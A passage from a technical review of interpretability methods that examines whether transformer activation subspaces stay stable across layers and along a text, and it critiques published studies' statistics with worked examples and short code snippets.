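| True angle | Tokens per segment | Own basis, training data | Global basis, training data | Own basis, held out | Other segment's basis, held out | Global basis, held out |
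|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 512 | 19.8 | 15.4 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 7.9 |
| 30° | 512 | 19.8 | 14.8 | 6.1 | 4.8 | 7.2 |
| 0° | 8,192 | 11.6 | 11.3 | 10.5 | 10.5 | 10.7 |
| 30° | 8,192 | 11.6 | 10.6 | 10.5 | 8.1 | 10.1 |

Separate bases perform better on the training data in all four cases, but on held-out data they perform better only in the last.

In the second case, the global basis performs better even though the segments really differ. The best single direction lies halfway between the two true ones, 15 degrees from each, and using it loses 7% of the signal variance. But the global fit uses twice as many tokens, and the resulting reduction in sampling error outweighs that loss. The two options perform equally well at about 2,700 tokens per segment.

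The angle between the two segments' estimated subspaces would not have been enough to choose between a shared basis and separate ones. At 512 tokens, the estimates lie 64 degrees apart when the true angle is 30 degrees, and 59 degrees apart when it is zero. The split-half correction recovers the true angle by dividing the expected cosine between halves of different segments, 0.28, by the expected cosine between halves of the same segment, 0.32. The result, 0.87, is the cosine of 30 degrees. So at this sample size, one can detect that the subspaces differ and still do better with a shared basis.

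With 8,192 tokens and a true angle of 30 degrees, separate bases keep about 4% more variance than the global basis. That is a reason to use them for reconstructing activations within each segment, but not for drawing one path through both segments, because the path needs common axes and the global basis loses very little.

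## How the subspace changes from layer to layer

The script set the simulated segments 30 degrees apart, but the angle between the subspaces of a trained model's layers has to be measured. Researchers have measured it for several kinds of subspace: the directions in which activations vary most, the directions that predict the output, and the directions that are active on a large share of tokens. Most results suggest that these subspaces change slowly in the middle of a network and faster near its ends. The results provide less evidence about whether one basis could serve every layer, because hardly any of the studies tested that.

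### A cloud that rotates and stretches

Sarfati and colleagues give the most explicit account of a rotating subspace. They applied SVD to the cloud of *Walden* chunks at each layer of GPT-2 medium, which gave 1,024 directions and singular values $\sigma_i(t)$ that measure how far the cloud extends along each direction at layer $t$. From one layer to the next, the cloud turned slightly and stretched.

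They turned this observation into a rule for predicting where a chunk will be $\tau$ layers later:

$$x(t+\tau) = R(t+\tau)\,\Lambda(t,\tau)\,R(t)^\top x(t) + w(t,\tau).$$

The columns of $R(t)$ are the directions at layer $t$, so $R(t)^\top x(t)$ gives the chunk's coordinates in that layer's basis. The diagonal matrix $\Lambda$ multiplies coordinate $i$ by $\sigma_i(t+\tau)/\sigma_i(t)$, and $R(t+\tau)$ maps the scaled coordinates onto the later layer's directions. The last term, $w$, is the error, which looked like Gaussian noise with the same variance in every coordinate, $0.64\,e^{0.18(t+\tau)}$. This variance grows by about 20% per layer. Because GPT-2 is deterministic, $w$ represents the error from applying a rule fitted to the whole cloud to a single chunk.

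To test the rule, Sarfati and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell predicted positions from real ones. It was 46% to 61% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. But the algebra guarantees much of this result. If the SVD of the positions at layer $t$ is $U\Sigma V^\top$ and the SVD at the later layer is $U'\Sigma'V'^\top$, the rule predicts $U'\Sigma'V^\top$, so the predicted cloud has exactly the right spread in every direction, whatever the layers in between do. Its mean is also about right, because the leading direction lies close to the mean. A linear classifier would struggle to separate the predicted and real clouds even if a chunk's position in the later layer were unrelated to its position in the earlier one.

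The variance of the errors for individual chunks depends on the layer being predicted, but not on how many layers the rule skips. If the rule followed individual chunks, it should predict layer 20 better from layer 19 than from layer 5. The equation thus describes the shape of the cloud better than the path of any chunk within it.

Chunks of random tokens followed a similar route through GPT-2 to the *Walden* chunks, although a linear classifier could separate the two at every layer. In a copy of the model with random weights, the paths were straight and nearly parallel, and the errors no longer fitted the Gaussian formula. When Sarfati and colleagues randomised only layers 13 to 24, the chunks only diffused around the points they had reached by layer 12. They conclude that training creates this kind of movement. Part of the effect may be due to small updates, since freshly initialised layers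 add updates that barely move a vector that twelve trained layers have made long. A fairer control would scale up the random layers so that their updates were as large as those of trained layers.

Llama 2 7B followed the same rule with different constants. Mistral 7B followed it up to layer 31, but the error at layer 32, the last, was much larger than expected. Llama 3.2 1B and 3B also departed from it at their last layer. Sarfati and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning might be responsible. Another possible cause to rule out is the model's final normalisation, which some software applies before returning the last layer's vectors. That step can change the geometry considerably. In Pythia-160M, Delisle and Tan found that the first principal component held 64% of the variance before normalisation and 6% after.

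### Would a fixed basis waste three quarters of the space?

In GPT-2 medium, the 256 leading directions preserve most of the next-token distribution. Sarfati and colleagues argue that these directions must change with depth, because otherwise the model could do without the other 768.

The data come only from the last token of each chunk of one book, so they don't show that three quarters of the space is useless to the model. Even if a fixed basis fits *Walden* at every layer, the other 768 directions could represent program code, other languages or other positions in the text.

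Truncating to 256 directions still changes the model's outputs, by a tenth of the divergence between outputs for unrelated inputs. If those outputs are 5 nats apart, for example, truncation causes a divergence of 0.5 nats. If the model's loss rose by that much, its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing among, would be multiplied by 1.6. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) tested six models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen families and concluded that all of them need 70–90% of their width, which would be at least 717 directions for GPT-2 medium. The two studies probably used different limits on acceptable damage, so 256 is better read as the number of directions needed for one such limit than as the dimension of the trajectory.

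The direct evidence of rotation is also limited, because the published chart compares single directions by rank, not subspaces. Expressing the leading directions across all layers takes every coordinate axis, but this is weak evidence of rotation, because a single fixed direction also needs every axis if all its entries are nonzero. The four directions charted at each of 24 layers make 96 vectors, which span at most 96 dimensions. The leading 256 directions at every layer make 6,144 vectors, which could span the whole space even if the directions tilted only very slightly between layers.

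Sarfati and colleagues report only truncations in each layer's own basis. Truncating every layer in one fixed basis would settle the question, and it takes only a few lines of PyTorch. The hook below projects the last token's vector after each layer of a GPT-2 model from the Transformers library.

```python
def keep(V, mu):              # V: (d, k), orthonormal columns
    def hook(module, args, out):
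        h = (out[0] if isinstance(out, tuple) else out).clone()
        h[:, -1] = mu + (h[:, -1] - mu) @ V @ V.T
        return (h, *out[1:]) if isinstance(out, tuple) else h
    return hook

handles = [layer.register_forward_hook(keep(V[i], mu[i]))
           for i, layer in enumerate(model.transformer.h)]
```

One run uses a list `V` of 24 separate bases, and the other uses 24 copies of a single basis fitted to all layers together. Both use the same means and scoring as the projection test. The rotation hardly matters for prediction if the shared basis does nearly as well at rank 256, but it matters a great deal if the shared basis needs rank 600 to match the separate ones.

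### Reading predictions from a middle layer

A layer's subspace can be chosen by which directions predict the model's output, as well as by which have high variance. Researchers use lenses for this, which map a middle layer's activations to probabilities for the next token. The simplest is the logit lens (2020), which treats the vector at any layer as if it were the last layer's output. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022) takes a similar approach.

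The tuned lens of 2023 adds a trained correction for each layer:

$$\tilde h_\ell = (I + A_\ell)\,h_\ell + b_\ell .$$

The corrected vector then goes through the final normalisation and the output matrix as usual. Training adjusts the matrix $A_\ell$ and the offset $b_\ell$ to make the lens's probabilities as close as possible to the model's. With both set to zero, the tuned lens reduces to the logit lens.

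*One Size Does Not Fit All* (2026) found that a lens needs more than a rotation to correct for how directions change between a middle layer of one model and its output. Applying the output matrix directly gave acceptable predictions only 0.3–1.4% of the time. A rotation combined with a single scale factor of about 10 raised this to 35–47%. A full matrix did better still, because it can suppress some directions while keeping others.

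### Three phases in the readout subspace

In *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026) compare layers using the corrections themselves. They trained a lens for every layer of eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They took the SVD of each layer's $A_\ell$ and kept the $k$ input directions to which it responds most strongly. They call the span of these directions the predictive readout subspace. They then computed the mean cosine of the principal angles between neighbouring layers' subspaces, with $k$ ranging from 1% to 50% of the stream's dimensions.

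In all eight models, the similarity rises over the first layers, stays nearly level for a long stretch and falls towards the end. On average, the rise takes up 20% of the depth, the level stretch 59% and the fall 21%.

Other measurements suggest what happens in each phase. During the rise, the activations spread into more directions. After the first layer, the lens ranks the model's final prediction first at 20–33% of positions, compared with about 1% for the logit lens. Over the level stretch, the lens's figure climbs to about 56%, while the logit lens stays between 3% and 10%. The prediction is forming, but the information isn't yet in the directions that the output matrix uses. It moves there in the last phase, when the logit lens reaches 30–50% and the updates become up to ten times as large. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* cites earlier observations that the last layers often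 barely update the stream, but that doesn't hold for these models.

The method would find three phases in almost any curve that rises and falls. It draws a straight line from each end of the curve to the curve's midpoint, and places a boundary where the curve is furthest from each line. It would split the parabola $1-(2x-1)^2$, where $x$ is the fraction of depth, 25/50/25, even though the parabola is smooth and has no phases. That is not far from the reported split of 20/59/21.

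Comparing models of different depths gives better evidence. In Qwen2.5, each extra layer lengthens the middle phase by 0.89 layers, the first by 0.11 and the last by 0.00. In OLMo2 the figures are 0.62, 0.26 and 0.11. The first and last phases thus take a roughly fixed number of layers, whereas all three would grow in proportion if deeper models stretched one curve over more layers. These figures come from only a few models per family.

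Lombardo and colleagues' plots of similarity scores don't show the chance level, which rises from about 0.19 when $k$ is 5% of the dimensions to 0.64 at 50%. Subtracting the chance level and dividing by 1 minus the chance level puts the scores on a common scale, where a score of 0.8 becomes 0.75 at 5% but only 0.44 at 50%. Chance can't explain the rise and fall in scores across layers, because the chance level is the same at every layer for a given $k$. But because the chance level increases with $k$, a high plateau at large $k$ is weaker evidence of similarity than it looks.

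The end of the curve is harder to interpret because of how the study defines the subspace. The lens applies $I + A_\ell$, but the subspace comes from $A_\ell$ alone, so it contains the directions that need the most correction. It omits directions that already match the output matrix and need no correction, even if the prediction depends on them. Near the last layer, little correction remains, and the top directions of $A_\ell$ may increasingly be due to chance variation in training. That could lower the similarity between neighbouring layers even if the model's own directions did not change.

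The lenses predict as well on held-out text as on training text, but two lenses that predict equally well can still have different leading directions. Training two lenses per layer on separate halves of the text and comparing their subspaces would show how much of the final fall is noise.

### Similar neighbours, different ends

A long plateau means that each layer's subspace resembles the next one's, but the first and last layers of the plateau can still differ greatly. Suppose a 40-dimensional subspace exchanges one of its original directions for a new one at each step. Neighbouring layers score 0.975, but the first and last of 32 layers share only nine directions and score 0.225. A steady rotation of 3 degrees per step has the same effect, leaving neighbours almost identical but adding up to 93 degrees over 31 steps.

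In a matrix that compares every layer with every other, a stable subspace appears as a block of high scores, while steady drift produces only a diagonal band. Lombardo and colleagues compute such matrices and note that the scores vary widely for small $k$, so some pairs of layers are much less alike than others. However, they base their three phases on comparisons between neighbouring layers.

*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) did find blocks of layers, but in another kind of subspace. Sun and colleagues used published sparse autoencoders for the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B. Some of the directions these autoencoders learn, called latents, are active on far more tokens than intended. For every pair of layers, they computed the median principal angle between the spans of each layer's latents that are active on more than 20% of tokens.

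Layers 0 to 4 share one subspace and layers 10 to 22 share another. The last few layers differ from both. The functions of these dense latents also change with depth. In early layers, many track a token's position in its sentence or paragraph, or whether it is a content word such as a noun or verb. In the middle layers, some track which of several topics the text is currently about. Near the output, some promote tokens that begin with a certain letter, and others adjust how confident the prediction is.

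The dense subspace seems to be a property of the model rather than of the autoencoders. At layer 25, Sun and colleagues removed it from the activations and trained a new autoencoder on what remained, which learned almost no dense latents. Removing the span of an equal number of ordinary latents did not have this effect.

For comparison, they drew 100 random non-dense latents at each layer, and the median angles between their spans were close to 90 degrees for all pairs of layers. Uniformly random subspaces of that size in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would give about 80 degrees, so the sampled latents were no more alike than chance. This doesn't show that the sparse directions change from layer to layer, because each autoencoder has about 16,000 latents. Even if every latent had an exact counterpart at the next layer, two random samples of 100 would share fewer than one on average. Following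 the same sparse features through the layers would be a stricter control.

We can also infer little about a PCA basis from the blocks. One pair of dense latents usually lines up with the first principal component, but the other dense latents lie mostly outside the span of the first five. A low-rank PCA could therefore miss most of the subspace that Sun and colleagues found to be stable.

### The first layer

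A transformer turns vectors that describe the current token into vectors that predict the next one. Chang and Bergen (2025) found in *Bigram Subnetworks* that much of this change happens in the first layer. For each layer of several GPT-2 and Pythia models, they fitted one linear map from the activations back to the input vectors and another forward to the final activations. They then took the median of the rotation angles in each map's eigenvalues, which would be about 90 degrees for a random rotation.

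In GPT-2 large, the first layer alone raised the median rotation back to the input from 0 to 56 degrees and lowered the rotation still needed to reach the output from 71 to 46 degrees.

These are not principal angles, so a 56-degree rotation does not by itself call for a new basis. A second measurement is closer to the question of projection. Chang and Bergen compared the covariance matrices of every pair of layers with

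$$\frac{\operatorname{tr}(C_iC_j)}{\lVert C_i\rVert_F\,\lVert C_j\rVert_F},$$

which falls if the high-variance directions turn but ignores a change in overall size. They first removed the leading direction, which otherwise tends to dominate. In Pythia 1B, the input vectors had low similarity to every later layer, while the later layers formed blocks of high similarity. A basis fitted to the input would therefore suit the rest of the model badly, which fits the poor 12% that Quemy's shared basis kept at the input of Pythia-160M.

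The change is tied to predicting the next token. Chang and Bergen searched for subnetworks, small sets of a model's weights that can predict the next token from the current one alone when all other weights except the embeddings and normalisation are set to zero. In Pythia 1B, 0.17% of the non-embedding weights were enough. Most of the similarities between layers in this subnetwork matched those in the full model, including the break after the input. In a random subnetwork of the same size, the activations passed through almost unchanged and all layers looked alike.

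The break may be less abrupt in some larger models. Fernando and Guitchounts tracked single coordinates of the stream in Llama 3.1 8B and found correlations above 0.8 between successive recordings, even in the earliest layers. But they recorded twice per layer, so each step covers only part of a layer's computation. Correlations of single coordinates also aren't directly comparable with rotations fitted to whole vectors.

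### Variance and readout at the last layer

At the output, the directions of highest variance and the directions that determine the prediction can differ sharply. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* uses the participation ratio, $(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2/\sum_i\lambda_i^2$, to measure how widely variance is spread, where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th principal direction. The ratio equals $n$ when $n$ directions share the variance equally. At the final layer it is 1.4 in GPT-2 small and 1.17 in GPT-2 medium, so one or two directions hold most of the variance. Yet keeping only GPT-2 small's 32 highest-variance directions, which hold 99% of the variance, raised perplexity from 29 to 269.

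This mismatch depends on the model. In the Pythia and Qwen models the paper tested, the final layer's participation ratio was between 23 and 113, and the directions with the most variance were roughly those with the most effect on the output. Cutting Pythia to 32 directions still worsened its predictions about as much as it did GPT-2's, giving a perplexity of 276, because the prediction depends on many more than 32 directions.

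*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) reports that the direction of a model's prediction lies 84 to 86 degrees from the main axes of variance. This is less remarkable than it sounds, because almost any direction in a high-dimensional space is nearly perpendicular to a given axis. At 84 degrees, about 1% of the direction's squared length lies along the axis, compared with an expected 0.1% for a random direction in 1,000 dimensions.

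Defining the readout subspace instead by the directions that the output matrix amplifies most can also miss what decides between two likely tokens, as Xu (2026) shows in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*. After "She poured the milk into the", both "cup" and "glass" are plausible. Raising both scores by the same amount doesn't change which word ranks higher, but a much smaller change in the difference between the scores can reverse their order.

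Xu tested this in ten models, including seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. He took the 5% of directions that the output matrix amplifies least and replaced each final activation's component in them with its average. This changed the scores over the whole vocabulary less than random changes of the same length did, but in every model it changed the predicted probabilities several times as much on average. An unusually large share of the difference between the two leading tokens lies in these directions.

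When Xu removed the weakest 5%, 10% or 20% of directions from the output matrix, the loss rose more than it did after removing the same number of random directions. Ranking directions by amplification therefore puts some of the most important ones last. These experiments cover only the final activation, so they don't show which directions matter at earlier layers, where more computation follows.

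### A stable middle, with different boundaries

| Study | Models | What it compares | Early layers | Middle layers | Last layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarfati and colleagues | GPT-2 medium, Llama 2, Mistral, Llama 3.2 | leading singular vectors, and errors of the rotate-and-stretch rule | some deviation from the rule | rule fits the cloud | large errors in Mistral and Llama 3.2 |
| Lombardo and colleagues | eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models | directions that a lens corrects most, in neighbouring layers | similarity rises | similarity highest | similarity falls |
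| Sun and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | spans of dense latents, for all pairs of layers | layers 0–4 alike | layers 10–22 alike | unlike earlier layers |
| Chang and Bergen | GPT-2 and Pythia, up to 1 billion parameters | fitted rotations, and covariances for all pairs | abrupt change in the first layer | blocks of similar layers in Pythia 1B | no comparable break reported |

The agreement about the middle layers is encouraging because the methods are different. An artefact of lens training, for instance, would not appear in sparse autoencoders. But the studies disagree about where the middle begins. In a 26-layer model, the average boundaries reported by Lombardo and colleagues would fall near layers 5 and 21, whereas the middle block in Gemma starts at layer 10. Between layers 5 and 10, neighbouring layers may already resemble each other while the subspace still drifts.

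The early layers seem to change abruptly in one study and hardly at all in another, partly because the studies start at different points. Chang and Bergen include the vectors that enter the first layer, but Gemma's layer 0 is the stream after the first layer, when an abrupt change would already have happened. The studies also look at different subspaces, and the directions that track a token's place in its sentence can stay fixed over five layers while the directions that predict the next token are still changing.

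A PCA basis may be stable across the middle layers because of a single direction. In Pythia-160M, Delisle and Tan found that the first component holds 5% of the variance at the input, 21% after layer 1 and 59% after layer 2. It holds 91–93% from layer 3 to layer 7, then falls to 45% at layer 10. In untrained copies of the model, it holds about 4–5% at every layer. If the component points the same way from layer 3 to layer 7, a basis fitted to any of these layers keeps over 90% of the variance at the others, even if all their remaining directions are unrelated. Only a comparison that excludes massive activations would show whether ordinary tokens also share a subspace across these layers.

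## Piecewise and sliding-window fits along a text

At a single layer, a text produces a sequence of activation vectors, one per token. A model is already divided into layers, but this sequence has no such divisions, so fitting separate subspaces to parts of it requires choosing the parts. One can cut the text into non-overlapping pieces, or slide a window along it and refit at each position. With either method, the fitted subspace can appear to rotate even when the underlying subspace is fixed.

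### Cutting the text into pieces

A piecewise fit for one text at one layer goes as follows.

1. Record the vector at every token, leaving out the first position and any other attention sinks.
2. Choose the boundaries: every 500 tokens, say, or at sentence ends, or wherever an algorithm detects a change.
3. Merge any piece that is too short for the intended rank with its neighbour.
4. Subtract each piece's own mean and take its $k$ leading directions.
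5. Compare the pieces' bases with each other and with one basis for the whole text, using tokens that none of the fits have seen.

Cutting a text into pieces of fixed length gives equally precise fits, but the boundaries fall in the middle of sentences. Cutting at sentence ends avoids this, but most sentences have so few tokens that a basis of moderate rank fits them perfectly. Sentence-level fits therefore need either a very low rank or data pooled from corresponding sentences in many texts.

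To detect boundaries, one can search for the division into $m$ pieces $P_1,\dots,P_m$ that minimises

$$\sum_{j=1}^{m}\sum_{t\in P_j}\lVert (I-V_jV_j^\top)(x_t-\mu_j)\rVert^2+\beta m ,$$

the total reconstruction error plus a price $\beta$ for each piece. Without the price, the search would keep cutting until every piece had $k+1$ tokens or fewer and the error was zero. (Regime-switching models go further and learn rules for movement within and between the pieces.)

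This search puts boundaries where the pieces happen to differ most, so finding a boundary is not evidence that the pieces differ. The simplest case is testing for a shift in the mean of one coordinate of uncorrelated noise. If the cut is chosen in advance, the $z$-score exceeds 1.96 in 5% of cases. If the cut is instead chosen to give the largest $z$-score anywhere in the middle 70% of the text, the 5% threshold rises to about 3. Running the same search on reshuffled versions of the text gives a threshold that accounts for the whole procedure. Using boundaries from the text itself, such as scene changes marked by a reader, avoids the problem.

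Step 5 is hard to apply to pieces of a single text because there are no other documents to hold out, and randomly held-out tokens resemble their neighbours in the training set. A workable compromise is to hold out a few continuous stretches within each piece and discard the tokens on either side of them.

### Sliding a window

A sliding-window fit uses a window length $n$ and a step $s$ instead of segment boundaries. One fits a basis to tokens 1 to $n$, moves the window by $s$ tokens, fits again, and tracks the principal angles between the subspaces. One still has to choose the centring and the rank, and the rank should be the same in every window.

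Brain-imaging researchers use this procedure to follow changing correlations between brain regions, and they face the same trade-off. *Positive Connectivity Predicts the Dynamic Intrinsic Topology of the Human Brain Network* uses windows of 15 scans, or 45 seconds. It notes that shorter windows follow brief changes better but estimate correlations less precisely, while longer ones give estimates closer to the average over the whole recording. *Executive function, limbic circuit dynamics and repetitive and restricted behaviors in children* gives the rule that a window should be longer than one cycle of the slowest fluctuation in the data. This rule is hard to apply to text, because a topic may come up only once, in which case the slowest fluctuation has no cycle.

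Estimation error seriously limits windowed fits to activations. In the earlier one-direction example, the directions estimated from two 512-token windows were 59 degrees apart, even though both windows had the same true direction.

Long windows blur the timing of a change and can also bias it. Suppose the tokens vary along one line with variance 4 up to some point, and along a perpendicular line with variance 1 after it. When a share $p$ of the window lies past the change, the window's variance is $4(1-p)$ along the old line and $p$ along the new one. The leading direction therefore doesn't switch until 80% of the window lies past the change, which is about 410 tokens late for a 512-token window. If the weaker segment comes first, the switch happens after about 100 tokens. Scaling every centred vector to length 1 moves the switch to the halfway point in both cases.

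### Why neighbouring windows look alike

Suppose the activations are pure noise in 4,096 dimensions and each window's subspace is the full span of its 50 tokens. If the window moves by five tokens, it shares 45 tokens with the previous one, so the two subspaces share 45 directions and their overlap is about 0.90. Two windows with no tokens in common have an overlap of 0.012. In a plot of neighbouring windows, the subspace would appear to change gradually, although the data have no structure.

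The same thing happens with larger windows and a real signal. When two windows share a fraction $f$ of their tokens, they also share about that fraction of their sampling error. If $c^2$ is the squared cosine between an estimated direction and the true one, and the true direction turns by $\varphi$ between the windows, the apparent angle $\theta$ is roughly

$$\cos\theta\approx c^2\cos\varphi+(1-c^2)f .$$

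The table shows this for windows of 8,192 tokens that move by a tenth of their length at each step, with the same signal and noise as in the earlier example ($c^2=0.948$).

| Steps between windows | Tokens shared | Apparent angle, true direction fixed | Apparent angle, true direction turning 1° per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 5.9° | 5.9° |
| 5 | 50% | 13° | 14° |
| 10 | none | 19° | 21° |
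| 20 | none | 19° | 27° |
| 40 | none | 19° | 43° |

Comparing neighbouring windows can't show whether a direction is fixed or turning. Over the first ten steps the angle grows in both cases, because the windows share fewer and fewer tokens. Once they share none, the angle stops growing if the direction is fixed but keeps growing if the direction drifts steadily. Drift should therefore be judged only on windows at least $n$ tokens apart.

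The following function returns the mean overlap at every distance between windows, together with the window means.

```python
import numpy as np

def drift(h, n, step, k):        # h: (tokens, d), one text, one layer
    V, mu = [], []
    for s in range(0, len(h) - n + 1, step):
        w = h[s:s + n]
        mu.append(w.mean(0))
        V.append(np.linalg.svd(w - mu[-1], full_matrices=False)[2][:k])
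    curve = {lag * step: np.mean([np.sum((V[i] @ V[i + lag].T)**2) / k
                                  for i in range(len(V) - lag)])
             for lag in range(1, len(V))}
    return curve, np.array(mu)   # read the curve from lag n onwards
```

Shuffling the text's activation vectors and running the function again gives a baseline. Overlapping windows still share tokens after the shuffle, so they reproduce the artefact. But shuffling single tokens also removes the resemblance between neighbours, which makes the windows' fits look more precise than they are. It is fairer to shuffle blocks of tokens that are longer than the distance over which activations are typically correlated. *Multimodal Imaging of Dynamic Functional Connectivity* describes a related problem in brain imaging, where sliding windows produce fluctuations in connectivity that have no biological cause.

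### A moving mean or a turning subspace

Subtracting each window's mean separates a shift in the mean from a rotation of the subspace, just as it does for layers. Plotting the two separately helps, with one graph showing the distance between window means and the other showing the overlap of the centred subspaces.

The window length decides what counts as mean, however. Suppose the correlation between two tokens along some direction is $e^{-h/\tau}$ when they are $h$ positions apart. The share of that direction's variance that goes into the window means is

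$$\frac{2(x-1+e^{-x})}{x^2},\qquad x=\frac n\tau .$$

With $\tau=100$, the moving mean takes up 85% of the variance in a 50-token window, leaving 15% for the PCA. In a 1,000-token window, it takes up only 18%. The same direction could therefore be a top principal component in long windows and be missing from the fit in short ones. Finding a different subspace after changing the window length doesn't necessarily show that the model works differently at the two scales.

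Position alone may cause part of the mean's movement. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* isolates this effect in models with rotary position encoding, which mark position by rotating vectors inside the attention heads. It uses 32 sequences, each with a start marker followed by 127 random tokens, so that only position varies systematically. Averaging the vectors at each position across the sequences estimates the positional mean and reduces the variance due to the tokens to 1/32 of its original value. Real text may produce a different positional mean, so averaging over many real documents gives a useful second estimate.

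### One text or many

A subspace fitted to tokens 400 to 450 of one text captures how activations vary within that passage. If the fit instead uses those positions across a thousand texts, it captures variation at that depth into a text, including differences between the texts.

Suppose each text has a constant topic, which varies across texts along $e_1$ with variance 9, while single words vary along $e_2$ with variance 4. The leading direction of a fit across texts is $e_1$, but within any one text it is $e_2$, because the topic doesn't vary there. These directions are 90 degrees apart even though the subspace doesn't change within any text. The angle between a fit to a window of one text and a fit across many texts is therefore not evidence of drift.

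Sarfati and colleagues fitted across texts, using the last token of each 50-token chunk. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) instead works within texts, decomposing the token vectors of each 32,000-token prompt and averaging the ordered singular values over prompts and training runs. This measures how evenly a typical prompt's activations spread, but the averaging discards their directions. If a hundred prompts each filled ten dimensions and had none in common, the averaged spectrum would show ten dimensions, but a single basis for all the prompts would need a thousand.

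Fits across texts can use a sample as large as the corpus, because tokens from different documents are nearly independent. As with neighbouring layers, it is best to fit positions 50 and 500 on different texts, so that the two fits don't share sampling error.

### How much of a token the preceding text spans

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, used both kinds of fit on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Within texts, they projected the vector at one token onto the span of the vectors at earlier tokens. They summed the variance of the projections over many texts and divided by the variance of the original vectors. With 500 preceding tokens, the span contained up to 80% of the variance.

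That is a strong dependence on context, but it is less informative about low-rank projection than it sounds. The activations from 500 tokens can span 500 dimensions, which would capture 22% of a random vector's squared length in Gemma and 12% in Llama. Real activations favour some directions in every text, so 500 tokens from an unrelated document would capture more than that. Whether a text needs its own basis depends on how much more its own past captures than another text's past does.

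Centring also affects the result, because Lubana and colleagues subtracted a mean taken across texts, not each text's own mean. Anything constant within a text, such as its topic or language, remains in the vectors, and the preceding tokens can account for it. Some of the 80% is the text's own mean, which a piecewise fit would subtract before looking for directions.

They estimated the effective number of dimensions at each position across texts by scaling the activations to length 1 and computing the participation ratio. The ratio rose steadily with position, but stayed nearly constant when they shuffled the positions within each text. They conclude that the representation becomes denser as context accumulates.

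The measure doesn't subtract a mean, though, so a shrinking common mean could also raise it. Suppose a vector common to all texts accounts for half of the squared length, and the rest is spread evenly over 100 directions. If the common vector's share then falls to 30%, the measure rises from 4.0 to 10.5, although the other 100 directions haven't changed. Shuffling can't separate these explanations because it removes both kinds of change, but repeating the estimate after subtracting the mean at each position would separate them.

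The similarity between a token and those 5 to 20 positions earlier also varied with position. Lubana and colleagues criticise sparse autoencoders because the usual training objective makes two assumptions that conflict with these measurements. It adds up a separate penalty for each token, which is equivalent to assuming that the latents at one token are independent of those at the next and that the number of active latents follows the same distribution at every position.

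Their alternative splits each activation into a part that an attention layer can predict from earlier tokens and a sparse remainder. It reconstructed activations about as well as ordinary sparse autoencoders. On web text, for example, it and the best autoencoder both explained 79% of the variance. So the wrong assumptions made reconstruction little worse. But in 50 short synthetic stories with abrupt changes of event, the predictable codes were much more similar within an event than between events, whereas the autoencoders' codes showed little similarity within or between events.

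The predictable part made up 74–81% of the reconstruction's length but explained only 11–17% of the variance on its own, compared with 64–66% for the remainder. Much of what persists in a text therefore seems to act like a slowly moving offset, which favours tracking the mean before resorting to a new basis in every window. This pattern may hold only for middle layers, since the predictable part no longer dominated about four fifths of the way through Llama.

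The statistics can also change along a text while the directions stay the same. In the model behind the dimension estimate, the dictionary of directions is fixed and only the coefficients change with position. Suppose three fixed directions have variances 6, 3 and 1 early in a text, and 1, 3 and 6 later. The best plane for each part contains its two highest-variance directions, so the two planes share only one direction and their overlap is 0.5. A single rank-3 basis still captures all the variance in both parts.

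### How long a direction stays correlated

Instead of refitting a basis in each window, one can fix a direction $u$ and measure how slowly the text moves along it. Let $x_t$ be the activation at token $t$ after subtracting the document's mean. The correlation at lag $h$ is

$$\rho_u(h)=\frac{u^\top C_h u}{u^\top C_0 u},\qquad C_h=\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\!\left[x_t x_{t+h}^\top+x_{t+h}x_t^\top\right],$$

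and the direction's timescale is the lag at which this first falls below a chosen threshold. PCA looks for directions that make the denominator large. Maximising the ratio, usually averaged over several lags, finds the slow directions instead.

A preliminary experiment on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B compared the leading PCA directions with directions chosen for slowness, using 5,000 web documents of 1,024 tokens each. The 90th-percentile timescale was one token among the 256 leading PCA directions, the same as for random directions. Among 256 directions chosen for slowness it was 17 tokens, and it fell to one when the tokens were in random order. About 31 directions accounted for most of the persistence. Projecting their span onto the 31 leading principal components kept only 9% of its squared length, compared with 1% expected by chance. Projecting it onto the leading 256 kept 52%, compared with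 11% by chance.

Combinations of fast directions can be slow. Suppose four PCA directions have equal variance, and one slow signal contributes a quarter of the variance of each, while everything else changes at random from token to token. Each direction then has a correlation of at most 0.25 between neighbouring tokens, but the right combination of the four cancels the random parts and has a correlation close to 1.

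If the result holds up, a low-rank PCA is a poor choice for following what persists along a text, even if its basis is perfectly stable. The experiment covered one layer of one model, and many of the slow directions appeared to track writing style, page formatting and website templates. A document keeps these properties throughout, so finding them doesn't show that the model updates a running variable in the same directions.

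### Timers in a fixed plane

Researchers can better test a running variable when they control its value. Zhang and Marin-Llobet (2026), in *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models*, built documents of short English and German sentences in which the language switched every three sentences and the topic every four. Each position has two timers, the number of sentences since the last language switch and the number since the last topic change. They recorded the vector at the end of each sentence in the middle layer of each of ten models.

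Before fitting, they subtracted each document's mean and removed any linear or quadratic trend in sentence position, so that a slow drift of the mean would not be mistaken for a timer. They then averaged the vectors for each of three timer values. These three averages span a plane, and the activations cycle between them as the text proceeds. On documents not used to fit the plane, removing the language timer's plane eliminated 84% of a newly trained decoder's above-chance accuracy for that timer, while removing the topic timer's plane eliminated 1.6%.

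A further experiment compared one plane fitted to six kinds of event, including language switches, speaker tags and punctuation, with a separate plane for each, in four models. The pooled plane recovered 78.5% of the above-chance decoding accuracy that each event's own plane gave. After the pooled plane was removed, the remaining event-specific directions still decoded better than random ones in all 24 combinations of model and event. A shared plane is therefore a good approximation for event timers in general, but a separate fit is better for studying one kind of event.

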